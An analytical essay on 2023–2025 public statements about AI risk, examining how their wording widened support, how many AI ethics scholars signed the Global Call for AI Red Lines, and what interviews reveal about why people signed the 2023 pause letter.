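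A signature on a list of 33 principles is even weaker evidence than usual of what a person cares about. Whittaker may have signed for the data rights and Bengio for the off-switch. The Project Liberty Institute attached a note saying that some of the liability and competition provisions would need more work. Anyone can add their name, and the published list includes a Brazilian professor several times and a signer who describes himself as a 12-year-old boy worried about "our depressing future as a species".

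## How wording was used to widen support

The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* needed 33 principles to hold its coalition together. Five of the earlier statements are much shorter, so their drafters had to choose which harms to name and where to put them. In the table below, social harms include lost jobs, disinformation and violations of rights, as well as the discrimination and surveillance that the present-harm camp mostly studies. The word counts exclude titles, notes and signatures.

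| Text | Length | Demand | Social harms in the operative text | Social harms in the preamble | Extinction named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 590 words | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | None in the pause itself; a later measure mentions economic and political disruption | Propaganda, loss of jobs | No |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words, plus a preamble of 78 | Make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority | None | None | Yes, in the operative text |
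| Right-to-warn letter, June 2024 | About 530 words | Four promises to protect staff who speak up | None, only "risk-related concerns" | Existing inequalities, manipulation, misinformation | Yes, in the preamble |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | About 185 words, 26 of them the demand | International agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | None | Disinformation, manipulation, mass unemployment, human rights violations | No |
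| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 30 words, plus a preamble of 90 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | None | Economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and civil liberties | Yes, in the preamble |

None of the five texts names discrimination, surveillance or exploited workers, either in its demand or in the reasons for it. Only the extinction statement names extinction in its demand. The division between reasons and demand is approximate for the pause letter and the Global Call, which don't mark where one ends and the other begins.

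Wording can widen support even if nobody intended it to. Organisers have explained why the extinction statement is so short, why the Global Call leaves out the word "extinction" and any specific red lines, and why the Statement on Superintelligence doesn't define its terms precisely. Explanations for the order of the harms and the condition on the superintelligence ban rest mostly on the texts themselves and other people's guesses.

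### Brevity

Dan Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about risks and remedies. Meyer reports that Hendrycks also thought longer statements could lose their core message and that "people might object to small details".

Adding claims to a text could greatly reduce its support. Suppose readers have a one-in-twenty chance of finding any given claim unacceptable, and a single unacceptable claim is enough to put them off. About 90% of readers would accept a text with two claims, but only about 36% would accept one with twenty. Real readers are often more forgiving, like Moshe Vardi, who signed the pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line. Others are less forgiving, like Zvi, who declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it deeply flawed, but signed both the extinction statement and the Statement on Superintelligence.

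The extinction statement names no harm that AI is already causing, either in the signed sentence or in the preamble above it. Yet in its press release, the Center for AI Safety called it "crucial" to address the harms that people around the world already feel, and Hendrycks mentioned misinformation as an immediate risk. Brevity doesn't explain the omission, since a clause about present harms would have added perhaps ten words. The reasons Hendrycks gave for leaving out policies and details don't explain it either.

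### Lists that run from social harms to catastrophe

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the risks "range from" entrenched inequality to possible extinction. The preamble of the Statement on Superintelligence similarly starts with economic obsolescence and ends with "even potential human extinction", and the pause letter's four questions start with propaganda and end with loss of control. People worried about jobs and people worried about extinction can both find their concern in such a list, and they can accept it without deciding which danger is the most likely or the worst.

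None of the drafters seems to have said that they arranged these lists to attract both camps, though that is a natural guess. The Future of Life Institute kept the same order in its press release, where Hardin describes the concerns as "beginning with" economic displacement. That might show a deliberate choice, or just that somebody copied the preamble. Even less is public about the right-to-warn letter. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* notes that the Associated Press described Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Ziegler, as co-organisers, but that little is publicly known about how the group formed.

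The Global Call lists risks ranging from engineered pandemics to human rights violations, and discusses loss of control in a separate paragraph.

A list of harms can include social harms that the demand does not address. One check is whether deleting a harm from the list would change what the demand does. The preamble to the Statement on Superintelligence mentions both civil liberties and extinction, and deleting either would leave the proposed ban unchanged. The ban would at least prevent superintelligence from causing extinction, but it would not help someone whose government already tracks them with ordinary facial recognition.

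The mention of inequality matters slightly more in the right-to-warn letter because the list of risks in the preamble is the only guide to which "risk-related concerns" the four principles protect. If the signers had mentioned only extinction, a company could more easily argue that an employee's complaint about a biased model was not covered.

### Examples in the FAQ

The Global Call demands red lines without naming any. Its preamble gives broad categories of harm, and only its FAQ mentions mass surveillance and the impersonation of humans, as examples it does not endorse. Someone could therefore sign because of the surveillance example even though the text they signed does not mention surveillance.

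Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA and was one of the lead organisers, wrote that the call was "intentionally broad" because the exact wording was finicky and had to come from a dedicated negotiation. He thought that including even one specific red line would probably have ended the project. The core team couldn't agree on the wording either, and Segerie thought some versions would have done more harm than good. The vagueness was therefore partly a way to get signatures and partly a result of the organisers' own uncertainty.

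The phrase "red lines" may have helped widen support because it already had a following. According to the OECD's site, thousands of citizens and experts consulted for the AI Action Summit had given priority to "clear and enforceable red lines for advanced AI", as had respondents to a poll of civil society. But people who support the phrase can have different prohibitions in mind. UNESCO's member states had applied the idea to social scoring and surveillance, and the scientists in Beijing had applied it to self-replication and deception.

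One critic showed how little the phrase rules out by inventing three more red lines: no AI that threatens a substantial share of jobs, no AI that says anything inaccurate, and no AI development that takes water from communities short of it. The critic considered all three terrible policies but could not see what distinguished them from the campaign's own examples. The critic thought this would probably lead to conflict later, when signers discovered they had agreed to drastically different things.

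Segerie accepted that the negotiations might be painful, but pointed out that governments had negotiated other treaties. He also thought that 300 media mentions of Nobel laureates wanting global AI regulation were a good result even if no policy followed. That is a reasonable defence if the aim was publicity, but it doesn't really answer the critic, because governments can't learn from such headlines what any of the laureates wants them to ban.

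Examples in an FAQ are also easy to change. The ones on children's safety and mass persuasion came later, so the earliest signers can't have endorsed them.

### Leaving out the word "extinction"

The clearest evidence that the wording was meant to widen support comes from the comments on the launch post, *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*. A reader was disappointed that the call did not mention extinction. An organiser replied that the team had "hesitated a lot" over the word and had deliberately not centred the message on it, because it "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing". The team wrote instead about losing meaningful human control, which the organiser described as a precursor to most of the worst scenarios, including extinction. People who feared extinction would therefore lose little by accepting this wording.

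Another reader agreed with the choice for a different reason, saying that "extinction" draws attention to what might happen after humans lose control, which is far more speculative, and invites people to dismiss the whole thing as science fiction.

The organiser was probably right that the word "extinction" would have put off some signatories, but "most" is hard to check. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, signed the extinction statement in 2023. Mary Robinson signed the Global Call and, a month later, the Statement on Superintelligence, which mentions extinction in its preamble. Two former presidents are a small sample, and Robinson may have found "even potential" extinction easier to accept than a text that centred on it.

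The organiser explained the wording by referring to heads of state and organisations, not AI ethics scholars. In its press release, the campaign likewise celebrated the call's reach beyond AI scientists to leaders in economics, human rights and diplomacy. Dropping "extinction" might also have made the text more acceptable to the present-harm camp, but only up to a point, because the second sentence of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* still begins "AI could soon far surpass human capabilities", which many people in that camp doubt.

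The omission of superintelligence from the examples drew criticism in the catastrophic-risk camp. One reader was disappointed. Another asked whether the organisers had avoided the subject to attract prominent signers, and worried that this would make it look less serious. The organiser answered that the red line on self-improvement was meant to cover the systems that would come before superintelligence.

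### A condition that softens a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence would allow its proposed ban to be lifted, which makes it milder than a permanent prohibition. Daniel Kokotajlo saw the provision for lifting the ban as a compromise with people like Dean Ball, but Ball objected to that very provision. Zvi doubted that Ball would have stayed silent about a permanent ban.

Kokotajlo signed the statement but was only guessing about the people who wrote it, so his remark is not direct evidence of their intentions. His guess is sensible, though, because in the Future of Life Institute's own poll, slightly more people wanted to wait until superhuman AI was proven safe than wanted it never to exist. Both groups could accept a conditional ban, but a permanent one would probably have lost many of those willing to wait.

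Each half of the condition put off some people who follow AI safety closely. In the comments on Tegmark's post about the two sides of AI safety, one person who had signed the extinction statement liked the requirement for scientific consensus and would "happily sign" if that were the whole text, but objected to the requirement for public buy-in. After decades of living in California, this commenter distrusted direct democracy and cited Brexit as a warning. This is a rare case of someone naming the exact clause that kept them from signing. But removing the clause might have lost people in the present-harm camp, who want the public to have a say.

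### The Rome appeal

The condition also appears in *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal to Pope Leo XIV and world leaders. A group convened by a Vatican foundation presented it on 12 September 2025, forty days before the Statement on Superintelligence. The appeal opposes allowing superintelligence before scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public has clearly consented. The Future of Life Institute's statement has the first condition almost word for word and replaces the second with "strong public buy-in".

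Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell helped write the Rome appeal, so the two texts very likely share a source. The condition may have come out of the discussions in Rome, which would make it a compromise with people quite different from Ball, or Tegmark may have brought the wording to Rome.

The group in Rome included both camps. Abeba Birhane, whose research documents how AI discriminates against minorities, sat with Tegmark, Bengio and Russell, as did the theologian Paolo Benanti. *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (LeggeZero, 2025), a newsletter whose author took part, describes how the group wrote the text line by line, sometimes heatedly, cutting adjectives, arguing over commas and debating what "superintelligence" meant. That last debate may have shaped the appeal's wording. The text describes technologies with the potential to surpass human intelligence and then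 attributes the word "superintelligence" to "many in the AI research community", so a sceptic can sign it without adopting the term.

Social harms are a major part of this appeal, which does not mention extinction. It begins with harm that AI is "already causing", including wider inequality and damage to the environment. Its eleven principles forbid the use of AI for social scoring, "unwarranted mass surveillance", and life-or-death decisions at borders and in healthcare. It also calls on scientists and policymakers to listen to data workers.

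Birhane and Tegmark co-wrote the declaration but talked about different parts of it. Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025) quotes Birhane calling it "an important move" and speaking of confronting the use of AI by governments and big technology companies "to power genocide and enable mass surveillance". Religion News Service (2025) quotes Tegmark asking why nobody has to meet any requirements before releasing superintelligence.

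That isn't necessarily a problem, since each part has its own demand. But "unwarranted" leaves room for disagreement, because a government that runs mass surveillance will usually say it is warranted.

### Principle first, detail later

Tegmark has defended the lack of precise definitions in the Statement on Superintelligence. He wrote that the idea was to leave the wording of laws and safety standards until there was the political will to ban unsafe or unwanted superintelligence. He compared this with laws against child pornography, where experts and legislators defined "child" and "pornography" only after there was broad agreement that some ban was needed. Scott Alexander had defended the statement similarly, and Hendrycks hoped that the extinction statement would lead people to think about policies.

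This argument is strongest when everyone agrees on the central cases and disagrees only at the edges. Legislators could argue about whether the age limit should be 16 or 18, but nobody was unsure about a photograph of a six-year-old. The Statement on Superintelligence has a fairly clear central case, a machine that is far better than humans at nearly everything. The Global Call doesn't have one, since its signers may have disagreed about whether the first red line should concern surveillance or self-replication, so for that text the argument mostly amounts to trusting the negotiators.

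Some people won't sign on those terms. In a reply to Tegmark, an OpenAI employee called the Statement on Superintelligence vague and hard to implement, and thought laws based on it would lead to bad results, such as companies or countries developing AI in secret.

Specific demands can also lose support. The right-to-warn letter has the most detailed demands of the five, yet OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, called its request "arbitrarily broad and underdefined". He feared that the fourth principle would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right. He thought a text limited to discussing risks without confidential material would have been enough. Zvi found the first three principles uncontroversial but agreed that the fourth was a lot to ask. The signers might have gained support at OpenAI by dropping it, but employees who had tried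 everything else would have lost its protection.

Critics can also attribute a specific demand to people who never made it. Zvi complained that opponents had for years used the pause letter as "a club" against anyone who warned about advanced AI, by assuming they had wanted a pause. A text that proposed no policy would be harder to use this way.

### What would show that wording changed who signed

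Comparing the signers of the five texts can't show whether wording widened support, because the texts differed in much more than wording. Only current and former employees could sign the right-to-warn letter, the Global Call was open only to prominent people and groups, and anyone could sign the Statement on Superintelligence. The organisers also had different contacts and reputations. Even the Rome appeal doesn't show that naming surveillance wins over AI ethics scholars, because Birhane helped write it, and being invited to do so may have mattered as much as its wording.

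To test the effect of wording properly, an organiser would list researchers, sort them into the two camps by their publications, and send each of them one of several drafts, chosen at random. One draft might mention extinction, another might replace it with loss of control, and a third might add a ban on mass surveillance to the operative text. The organiser would record who signed, who refused and who never replied. To detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share who sign, each draft would have to go to about 200 people in each camp. The test would therefore need a large number of scholars, and they would probably compare their drafts within a day.

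No organiser seems to have published a test like this. The nearest thing is the Global Call's "early experiments with signatories", which its organiser mentioned when explaining why the team preferred the phrase "loss of control" to "extinction". The feedback was that policymakers and the public would find "loss of control" more concrete. The organiser did not say how many people took part, which drafts they saw or whether any of them were AI ethics scholars. In 2023, YouGov compared different wordings about a pause and found only small differences, but it asked ordinary Americans, most of whom had no stake in the dispute between the camps.

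## What the signature lists show about AI ethics scholars

Some AI ethics scholars signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, among them Kate Crawford, who studies the social and environmental costs of AI, and the robot ethicist Alan Winfield. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* has four authors, none of whom signed. A selective choice of names could make the present-harm camp look either supportive or hostile, so a count is needed to find out how common signing was.

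Nobody seems to have published a count of the AI ethics scholars who did and didn't sign the Global Call or any of the other statements. The closest study is by Struckman and Kupiec, who interviewed signers of the pause letter. They wrote to the first hundred signers with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signers at MIT, reasoning that messages from MIT addresses would reach them. This was a sensible way to get interviews, but a sample of signers can't show how many AI ethics scholars didn't sign.

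### How to count

A fair count starts with a group chosen before anyone looks at the signatures, such as everyone who published at least two papers at FAccT or AIES before the statement came out. Checking each person against the signature list then gives the share of the group who signed. Anyone who starts from the signatures will nearly always find a few ethicists among several hundred names, and people working from memory tend to think of famous critics.

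The share of ethics scholars who signed should also be compared with the share of safety researchers who did, because most people don't sign most letters. If the shares were 10% and 12%, for example, the low figure for ethics scholars wouldn't by itself show that they rejected the letter. The two groups should be of similar seniority, because organisers look for well-known names.

Small samples give very uncertain estimates of the share of scholars who signed. If 5 of 50 randomly chosen ethics scholars had signed, the estimate for all such scholars would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%. With 50 of 500, the interval would narrow to about 8% to 13%. Comparisons between small samples are even less certain. If 10 of 50 safety researchers had signed, twice as many as in the ethics group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

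These intervals assume a random sample. People who signed a protest in 2023 are not a random sample of AI ethics scholars, because they were unhappy with the direction of the debate, or at least with a draft law. Adding more protesters would narrow the intervals without making the sample more representative.

Matching names is also error-prone. In its notes to the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute cited the fourth Stochastic Parrots author as "Shmitchell", a pseudonym that Margaret Mitchell used on the paper, so a whole-word search for "Mitchell" would miss her. It is just as easy to confuse two people who share a surname. The Global Call's signers include Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, who is not the Anthony Barrett who worked on AI security at Berkeley and signed a policy brief in 2023. The signers also include two people called Krueger.

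### How names got onto the lists

Anyone could sign the pause letter through an open form, and the published total depended on how quickly the Future of Life Institute checked the names. Kahn (2023) reported over 1,100 signatories on 29 March 2023 in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 two days later. But in an FAQ also dated 31 March, the institute claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, which makes at least 3,300 people unless many belonged to both groups. The institute may have counted signatures it had not yet displayed, or it may have updated the FAQ later. Its page showed 31,810 signatures in August 2026, and a figure of over 50,000 has also circulated.

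The total number of signatures is a poor denominator for measuring AI ethics scholars' participation because it grows over time. If 20 scholars had signed the pause letter by 31 March 2023 and no more had joined, they would make up about 1% of the names on that date and 0.06% of those in August 2026. Dividing the number of scholars who signed by the number who could have signed avoids this problem.

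The Statement on Superintelligence also has an open signature form and conflicting totals. A July 2026 copy of the statement's site gives 71,390 signatures, while the Future of Life Institute's index of letters gave 134,015 in August. Neither page explains the gap. The institute's checks should keep out most invented names, but they can't ensure that the list represents any profession.

The Global Call is different because its organisers wanted only prominent signers and probably approached many of them through their own networks. An ethics scholar outside those networks might never have heard from them. The organisers seem to have loosened this restriction later. In May 2026, the *Individual Signatories* page of the Global Call for AI Red Lines listed several hundred more names after the initial ones, including a parish priest, a neurologist, many students and at least one high-school pupil.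 By then, a scholar could probably have signed without an invitation.

The organisers' review missed at least two people who appear twice on the page under slightly different job titles. The most famous signers appear only on the campaign's home page, so searching only the list of individual signatories would miss Crawford.

### Seventy-one people from 2023

The signers of the 2023 counter-statements are a group of people to look up, but some of the signature lists are no use for this. Most signers of the BCS letter were not AI ethics scholars. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Cantwell-Corn (2023) named many organisations that signed the unions' letter to Rishi Sunak, but none of the academics. The press release gives the total first as more than 100 "organisations, experts and campaigners" and then as more than 100 organisations. Computer Weekly repeated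 the second version.

Two of the texts have short signature lists that anyone can check. One is Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues' *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (2023), the April policy brief on the EU's AI Act. Counts of its signatories still differ. The AI Now Institute reported that over 50 had joined the lead authors, and the Mozilla Foundation reported 57. The document itself lists 63 people and nine institutions, including the lead authors. The other is the statement by civil society participants in the Bletchley summit. AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing* and Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Communique* (2023) list the same twelve signers, five of them individuals.

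Timnit Gebru signed the brief. Adding the other three Stochastic Parrots authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, makes 71 people.

The brief's signers were more mixed than its leadership suggests. Dan Hendrycks signed its demands for regulating general-purpose AI alongside Gebru, about seven weeks before he published the extinction statement. David Krueger also signed, as did Olle Häggström, who writes about the risk of human extinction, and six people from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that works mainly on the most advanced systems. This makes the brief stronger evidence of agreement between the camps than the Bletchley statement, which had only one think tank from the catastrophic-risk side. The brief's signers also provide a comparison group, since members of both camps signed the same text in the same month.

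Sorting the 71 people requires some judgement. Sixteen fairly clearly fit the narrow definition of an AI ethics scholar, a researcher known mainly for work on fairness, bias and accountability: the four people who wrote Stochastic Parrots, Abeba Birhane, Reuben Binns, Sorelle Friedler, Ben Green, Alex Hanna, Sayash Kapoor, Os Keyes, Arvind Narayanan, Deborah Raji, Irene Solaiman, Zeerak Talat and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. Fifteen are closer to the catastrophic-risk camp: the nine already mentioned, plus Michael Aird, Anthony Barrett, Haydn Belfield, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and Anna Katariina Wisakanto. The other 40 work on rights, law, policy or the governance of AI, or are hard to place.

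Looking up all of them in the Global Call's lists from May and July 2026 gives these results:

| Group | People | Found | Not found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and accountability researchers | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| Rights, law, policy and governance, or hard to place | 40 | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| Closer to the catastrophic-risk camp | 15 | 4 | 11 | 27% |
| Everyone | 71 | 8 | 63 | 11% |

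The four in the last group are Hendrycks, Krueger, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Wisakanto. The four in the middle group are Cyrus Hodes, Niki Iliadis, Nicolas Miailhe and Jessica Newman.

An exact-match search would have missed three of the eight names because the brief misspells Krueger and Miailhe and omits the accents in Ó hÉigeartaigh. Hendrycks, Iliadis and Miailhe appear only on the home page.

This analysis cannot be repeated for the Statement on Superintelligence, because the July 2026 copy of its site preserves the text and the signature total but no names. Hardin names 25 signers in the press release, not counting the Future of Life Institute's own officers, and none of them is among the 71. But those 25 are a tiny part of the list, and the institute chose them because they were famous or politically surprising. All 71 people therefore count as "not checkable" for that statement. At least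 seven of the 25 also signed the Global Call, including Mary Robinson, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoğlu.

### Does the definition change the answer?

Under the narrow definition, none of the 16 scholars signed. A wide definition would add the 40 people in the middle group, making it 4 out of 56, or 7%. That share is slightly inflated because it includes Iliadis, a lead organiser of the Global Call, and Miailhe, who founded The Future Society, one of the organisations behind it. Excluding the four people in the group who came from The Future Society leaves 2 out of 52, about 4%. Neither of those two signers is an obvious representative of the present-harm camp. Hodes went on to found AI Safety Connect, and Newman directs the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley.

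Some of the sorting is debatable, but moving people between groups does not change the result for ethics scholars much. For example, Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker could reasonably count as accountability researchers, but none of them signed the Global Call, so the narrow result would stay at zero. Moving the Centre for the Governance of AI's six people into the wide group would lower that group's share slightly, to 4 out of 62, and raise the catastrophic-risk group's to 4 out of 9.

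The gap between 0 out of 16 and 4 out of 15 comes from two small groups. Even if the 16 were a random sample, zero would be compatible with a true share of up to about 19%. They are far from random, since several wrote or led protests. The count is better evidence about a well-known circle of mostly American and British critics than about AI ethics scholars in general.

The FAccT statement has more signers and would provide a bigger sample. A few of its best-known signers suggest a similar pattern. Andrew Critch and Roman Yampolskiy, both from the catastrophic-risk camp, also signed the Global Call. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League did not, nor did Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, the two Oxford ethicists who had signed the BCS letter. However, these are spot checks of famous names, and a proper count should not start from those.

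### Ethics and rights figures who did sign

Starting from the Global Call's own list gives a more favourable picture. It can't show what share of scholars signed, but it does show that the appeal reached beyond the catastrophic-risk camp. These signers are among the clearest examples:

| Signer | Position or work | Fairness researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Dino Pedreschi | Computer scientist at the University of Pisa, known for early work on finding discrimination in data | Yes |
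| Fabian Lütz | Researcher in algorithmic discrimination, University of Lausanne | Yes |
| Kate Crawford | University of Southern California and Microsoft Research; co-founded the AI Now Institute | Borderline |
| Alan Winfield | Professor of robot ethics, UWE Bristol | No |
| Merve Hickok | President, Center for AI and Digital Policy | No |
| Marc Rotenberg | Founder, Center for AI and Digital Policy | No |
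| Urvashi Aneja | Founder, Digital Futures Lab | No |
| Catelijne Muller | President, ALLAI, a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI | No |
| Rachel Adams | Founder, Global Center on AI Governance | No |
| Gry Hasselbalch | Co-founder, DataEthics | No |
| Wendell Wallach | Former chair of technology and ethics studies at a Yale bioethics centre | No |

Even the organisers' vetting did not catch every error: Muller's first name appears as "Cateijne", so a search for the correct spelling fails.

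AI ethics scholars therefore did sign the Global Call under either definition, but only a handful of signers meet the narrow one. Pedreschi and Lütz specialize in discrimination, and neither was prominent in the public quarrel of 2023. Signers who meet the wide definition are much easier to find. Besides those in the table, they include Joe Cannataci, a former UN Special Rapporteur on privacy, and Guido Scorza, a member of the board of Italy's data protection authority.

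Many of the ethics and rights figures who signed are based outside the United States, in countries such as Italy, Switzerland, Denmark, the Netherlands, India and South Africa. The narrow group of 16 is mostly American. Location might matter more than the difference between the camps. The lead organisers came from a Paris non-profit and from The Future Society, which is active in European and UN policy. They probably knew European officials and governance experts better than they knew fairness researchers at American universities. Those researchers' attitudes could also explain the pattern, and the lists alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

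Rotenberg and Hickok also show why it is risky to treat "ethics" and "catastrophic risk" as fixed camps. In the week of the pause letter, their center asked the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, to stop new GPT releases, according to the Future of Life Institute. This was a demand for immediate action against a product already in use. Two years later, Rotenberg and Hickok supported red lines that were also meant to cover loss of control.

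### From the 2023 protests to the 2025 call

Organisations that took part in the protests went on to support the Global Call about as rarely as individuals did. The brief, the Bletchley statement and the press release for the unions' letter name 31 different organisations, counting Mozilla and its foundation as one. Of these, only Connected by Data is listed among the Global Call's supporting organisations.

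Connected by Data is a significant exception, because it had helped to coordinate the unions' protest against the Bletchley summit's focus on remote risks. Its campaigner Adam Cantwell-Corn called for AI policy that served the wider public instead of "narrow interests". In 2025 it supported the Global Call, which warned that AI might soon far surpass human capabilities. It may not have changed its mind, since the Global Call also mentions human rights violations and mass unemployment, and calls for governments to set rules for the companies, which is close to what the protesters had wanted.

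Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, signed the 2023 letter and later the Global Call. Beeban Kidron's children's rights organisation, 5Rights, signed the letter but not the Global Call, which Kidron signed in her own name. José Varela, who is responsible for AI at the Spanish trade union UGT, also signed the Global Call individually, although none of the union federations named in the press release appears on its list.

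In July 2026, the organisations listed on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* site did not include the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, Mozilla, AlgorithmWatch, Data & Society or DAIR. These include many of the best-known institutions in the present-harm camp, so their absence is more informative than that of a few individuals would be.

A count based only on the Global Call would also leave out Whittaker and the American union federation AFL-CIO, although Whittaker and the federation's technology institute later supported *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

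### Why a missing name is not a refusal

Marcus nearly missed the 2023 protest letter because it was "lost in my email". After finding and signing it, he called it "perhaps historic". Anyone who had searched for his name a little earlier would have recorded him as a non-signer, even though he agreed with the letter and just hadn't read his messages.

An organisation's absence is even harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute is not among the Global Call's supporting organisations, but its president, Max Tegmark, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, and its co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Victoria Krakovna all signed as individuals, so its absence does not show that it opposed red lines. The Center for AI and Digital Policy is also missing, although both of its leaders signed. Some organisations may need board approval to sign, or prefer to campaign under their own name.

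The same caution applies to people with a record of signing. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Seth Lazar each backed statements from both camps in 2023, but neither is on the Global Call's list. Birhane, one of the 16 in the narrow group, is also absent. Yet she had just helped to write the Rome appeal, so her absence doesn't show that she would never support a text that warns of loss of control.

A count of absences should separate scholars who declined an invitation, those who never answered one, and those who were never invited. Suppose again that 5 of 50 ethics scholars signed, and that the organisers had invited only 20 of them. If all five signers were among those 20, a quarter of those invited signed. The other 15 either declined or did not answer, and some may never have opened the invitation. The Global Call's organisers could work out the actual figures from their correspondence, but they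 have not published them.

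## Why people signed: interviews and first-person accounts

The fullest evidence on why people signed is still the study by Struckman and Kupiec, who questioned early signers of the pause letter in spring 2023. For the 2025 statements, the evidence is mainly short quotations that the organisers chose and a few articles by people who signed.

### What the MIT students asked

Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, asking each for half an hour to discuss the letter, how far they agreed with it, and their hopes for AI. Of these, 37 (about 26%) responded, and 21 of those spoke to them. For people too busy to talk, they wrote two online forms, with 20 and 11 questions.

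Both forms contained the same ten statements to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that a moratorium on AI was necessary and another that it would happen, so a person could want a pause without expecting one. Others were that the letter reflected the signer's own thoughts and that signers largely agreed with each other. The longer form included the question "What makes you nervous about AI?" Since none of the questions mentioned extinction or discrimination, the answers probably reflect what was already on people's minds.

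### Signing without expecting a pause

Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, though some wanted one. The psychiatry professor Peter Reiner thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". But Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust each other to stop.

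According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority of the signatories they interviewed also did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. "Doomsday is not upon us," Moshe Vardi told them. He did not say whether it was coming, but he wanted people to deal with the dangers already present. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued by contrast that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it.

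Their reasons for signing were often quite separate from their opinion of the text:

| Signer | View of the letter or its chances | Reason for signing |
|---|---|---|
| Moshe Vardi | "Disagreed with almost every line" | Many technology leaders were saying publicly, for the first time, that AI is too important to leave to the free market |
| Ricardo Baeza-Yates, Northeastern University | Thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong | Expected the main signers' names to give it public impact |
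| Alessandro Perilli | Expected no pause and did not want OpenAI to stop its work | Wanted the press and regulators to pay attention |
| Alan Winfield | Thought a thousand signatures would make no difference | Wanted regulators to act on AI's "extraordinary risks" |
| Joe Kwon, who studies how models behave in new situations | Allowed that the moratorium might fail | Would be happy if the letter drew attention to risks and proposed rules |
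| James Koppel | Considered anything more powerful than GPT-4 unsafe to develop | Would do a lot to persuade even one person to take the risks more seriously |

Struckman and Kupiec sorted the motives by audience. Signers wanted to give developers a reason to slow down, to push regulators to act, and to make the public aware of the risks, but they had doubts about each audience. Perilli did not believe that people with a chance to build the first human-level AI would let researchers or ethicists get in their way. John Edwards, a retired business school professor, thought governments generally understood technology only as a source of tax revenue.

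Attracting attention was the most realistic of these aims, and the letter didn't have to be right to do that. This helps explain how Vardi could sign a text he mostly rejected. A demand that nobody expected the companies to meet could still make the news and start an argument about regulation.

### The harms signers named

Most of the interviewees worried about jobs. Perilli, who had until recently represented a major automation product, said he had never before felt this kind of risk as a technologist. Benjamin Rosman feared that large numbers of unemployed people would have no stake in their society's success, which could lead to violence.

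Several signatories worried about misinformation. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), pointed out that a respectable journalist retracts a false story, and wondered how anyone would get a chatbot to do the same. Rosman expected criminals to clone people's voices to fake kidnappings. Others worried about people becoming attached to chatbots. Baeza-Yates mentioned a suicide in Belgium that a chatbot may have encouraged.

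Signers also talked about corporate power. Reiner thought a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest countries. Winfield objected that huge companies were now profiting from publicly funded research.

Some of their concerns fit what scholars call "AI colonialism", the idea that AI repeats colonial patterns by exploiting cheap labour and spreading its makers' culture. Winfield was angry about the treatment of Kenyan content moderators, who viewed traumatising material for hours a day, for low pay and without psychological support. Perilli did not want the entire world to use an assistant shaped by a privileged young man at a top university. Very few people mentioned the environment, though Winfield thought it absurd to build ever more complex AI during a climate emergency.

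These answers overlap with the present-harm camp's concerns about labour, disinformation and concentrated power, but discrimination and surveillance, two of that camp's central subjects, hardly appear. The clearest remark about surveillance came from a non-signer, Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft executive who regretted helping to release facial recognition that government agencies could use to harm citizens. The answers therefore don't show that most early signers were fairness researchers who put up with some language about digital minds.

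Many signers of a letter about powerful machines wanted to talk about jobs and fraud, and those priorities may not have been unusual for people in the field. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey in which 3,718 AI researchers said what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. A larger group named the control or alignment of future systems, and far more were concerned about how people use AI outside the laboratory. Researchers could take extinction seriously without ranking it first, so the 3% doesn't measure how many believe in the risk.

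### How much weight the interviews can bear

Struckman and Kupiec ran their survey over about three weeks as student coursework. Their paper was not peer-reviewed, and they acknowledged its "unabashed sampling bias". Respondents approved how the paper presented them, which guards against misquotation but lets them tone down what they said.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. If 30 of the 37 respondents rejected the apocalyptic scenario, the share of everyone emailed who rejected it could be anywhere from about a fifth (if all 106 people who never answered believed in it) to 95% (if none of them did). Nothing in the study narrows that range. The paper also mostly uses words such as "several" and "many" instead of counts, so readers can't rank the harms precisely.

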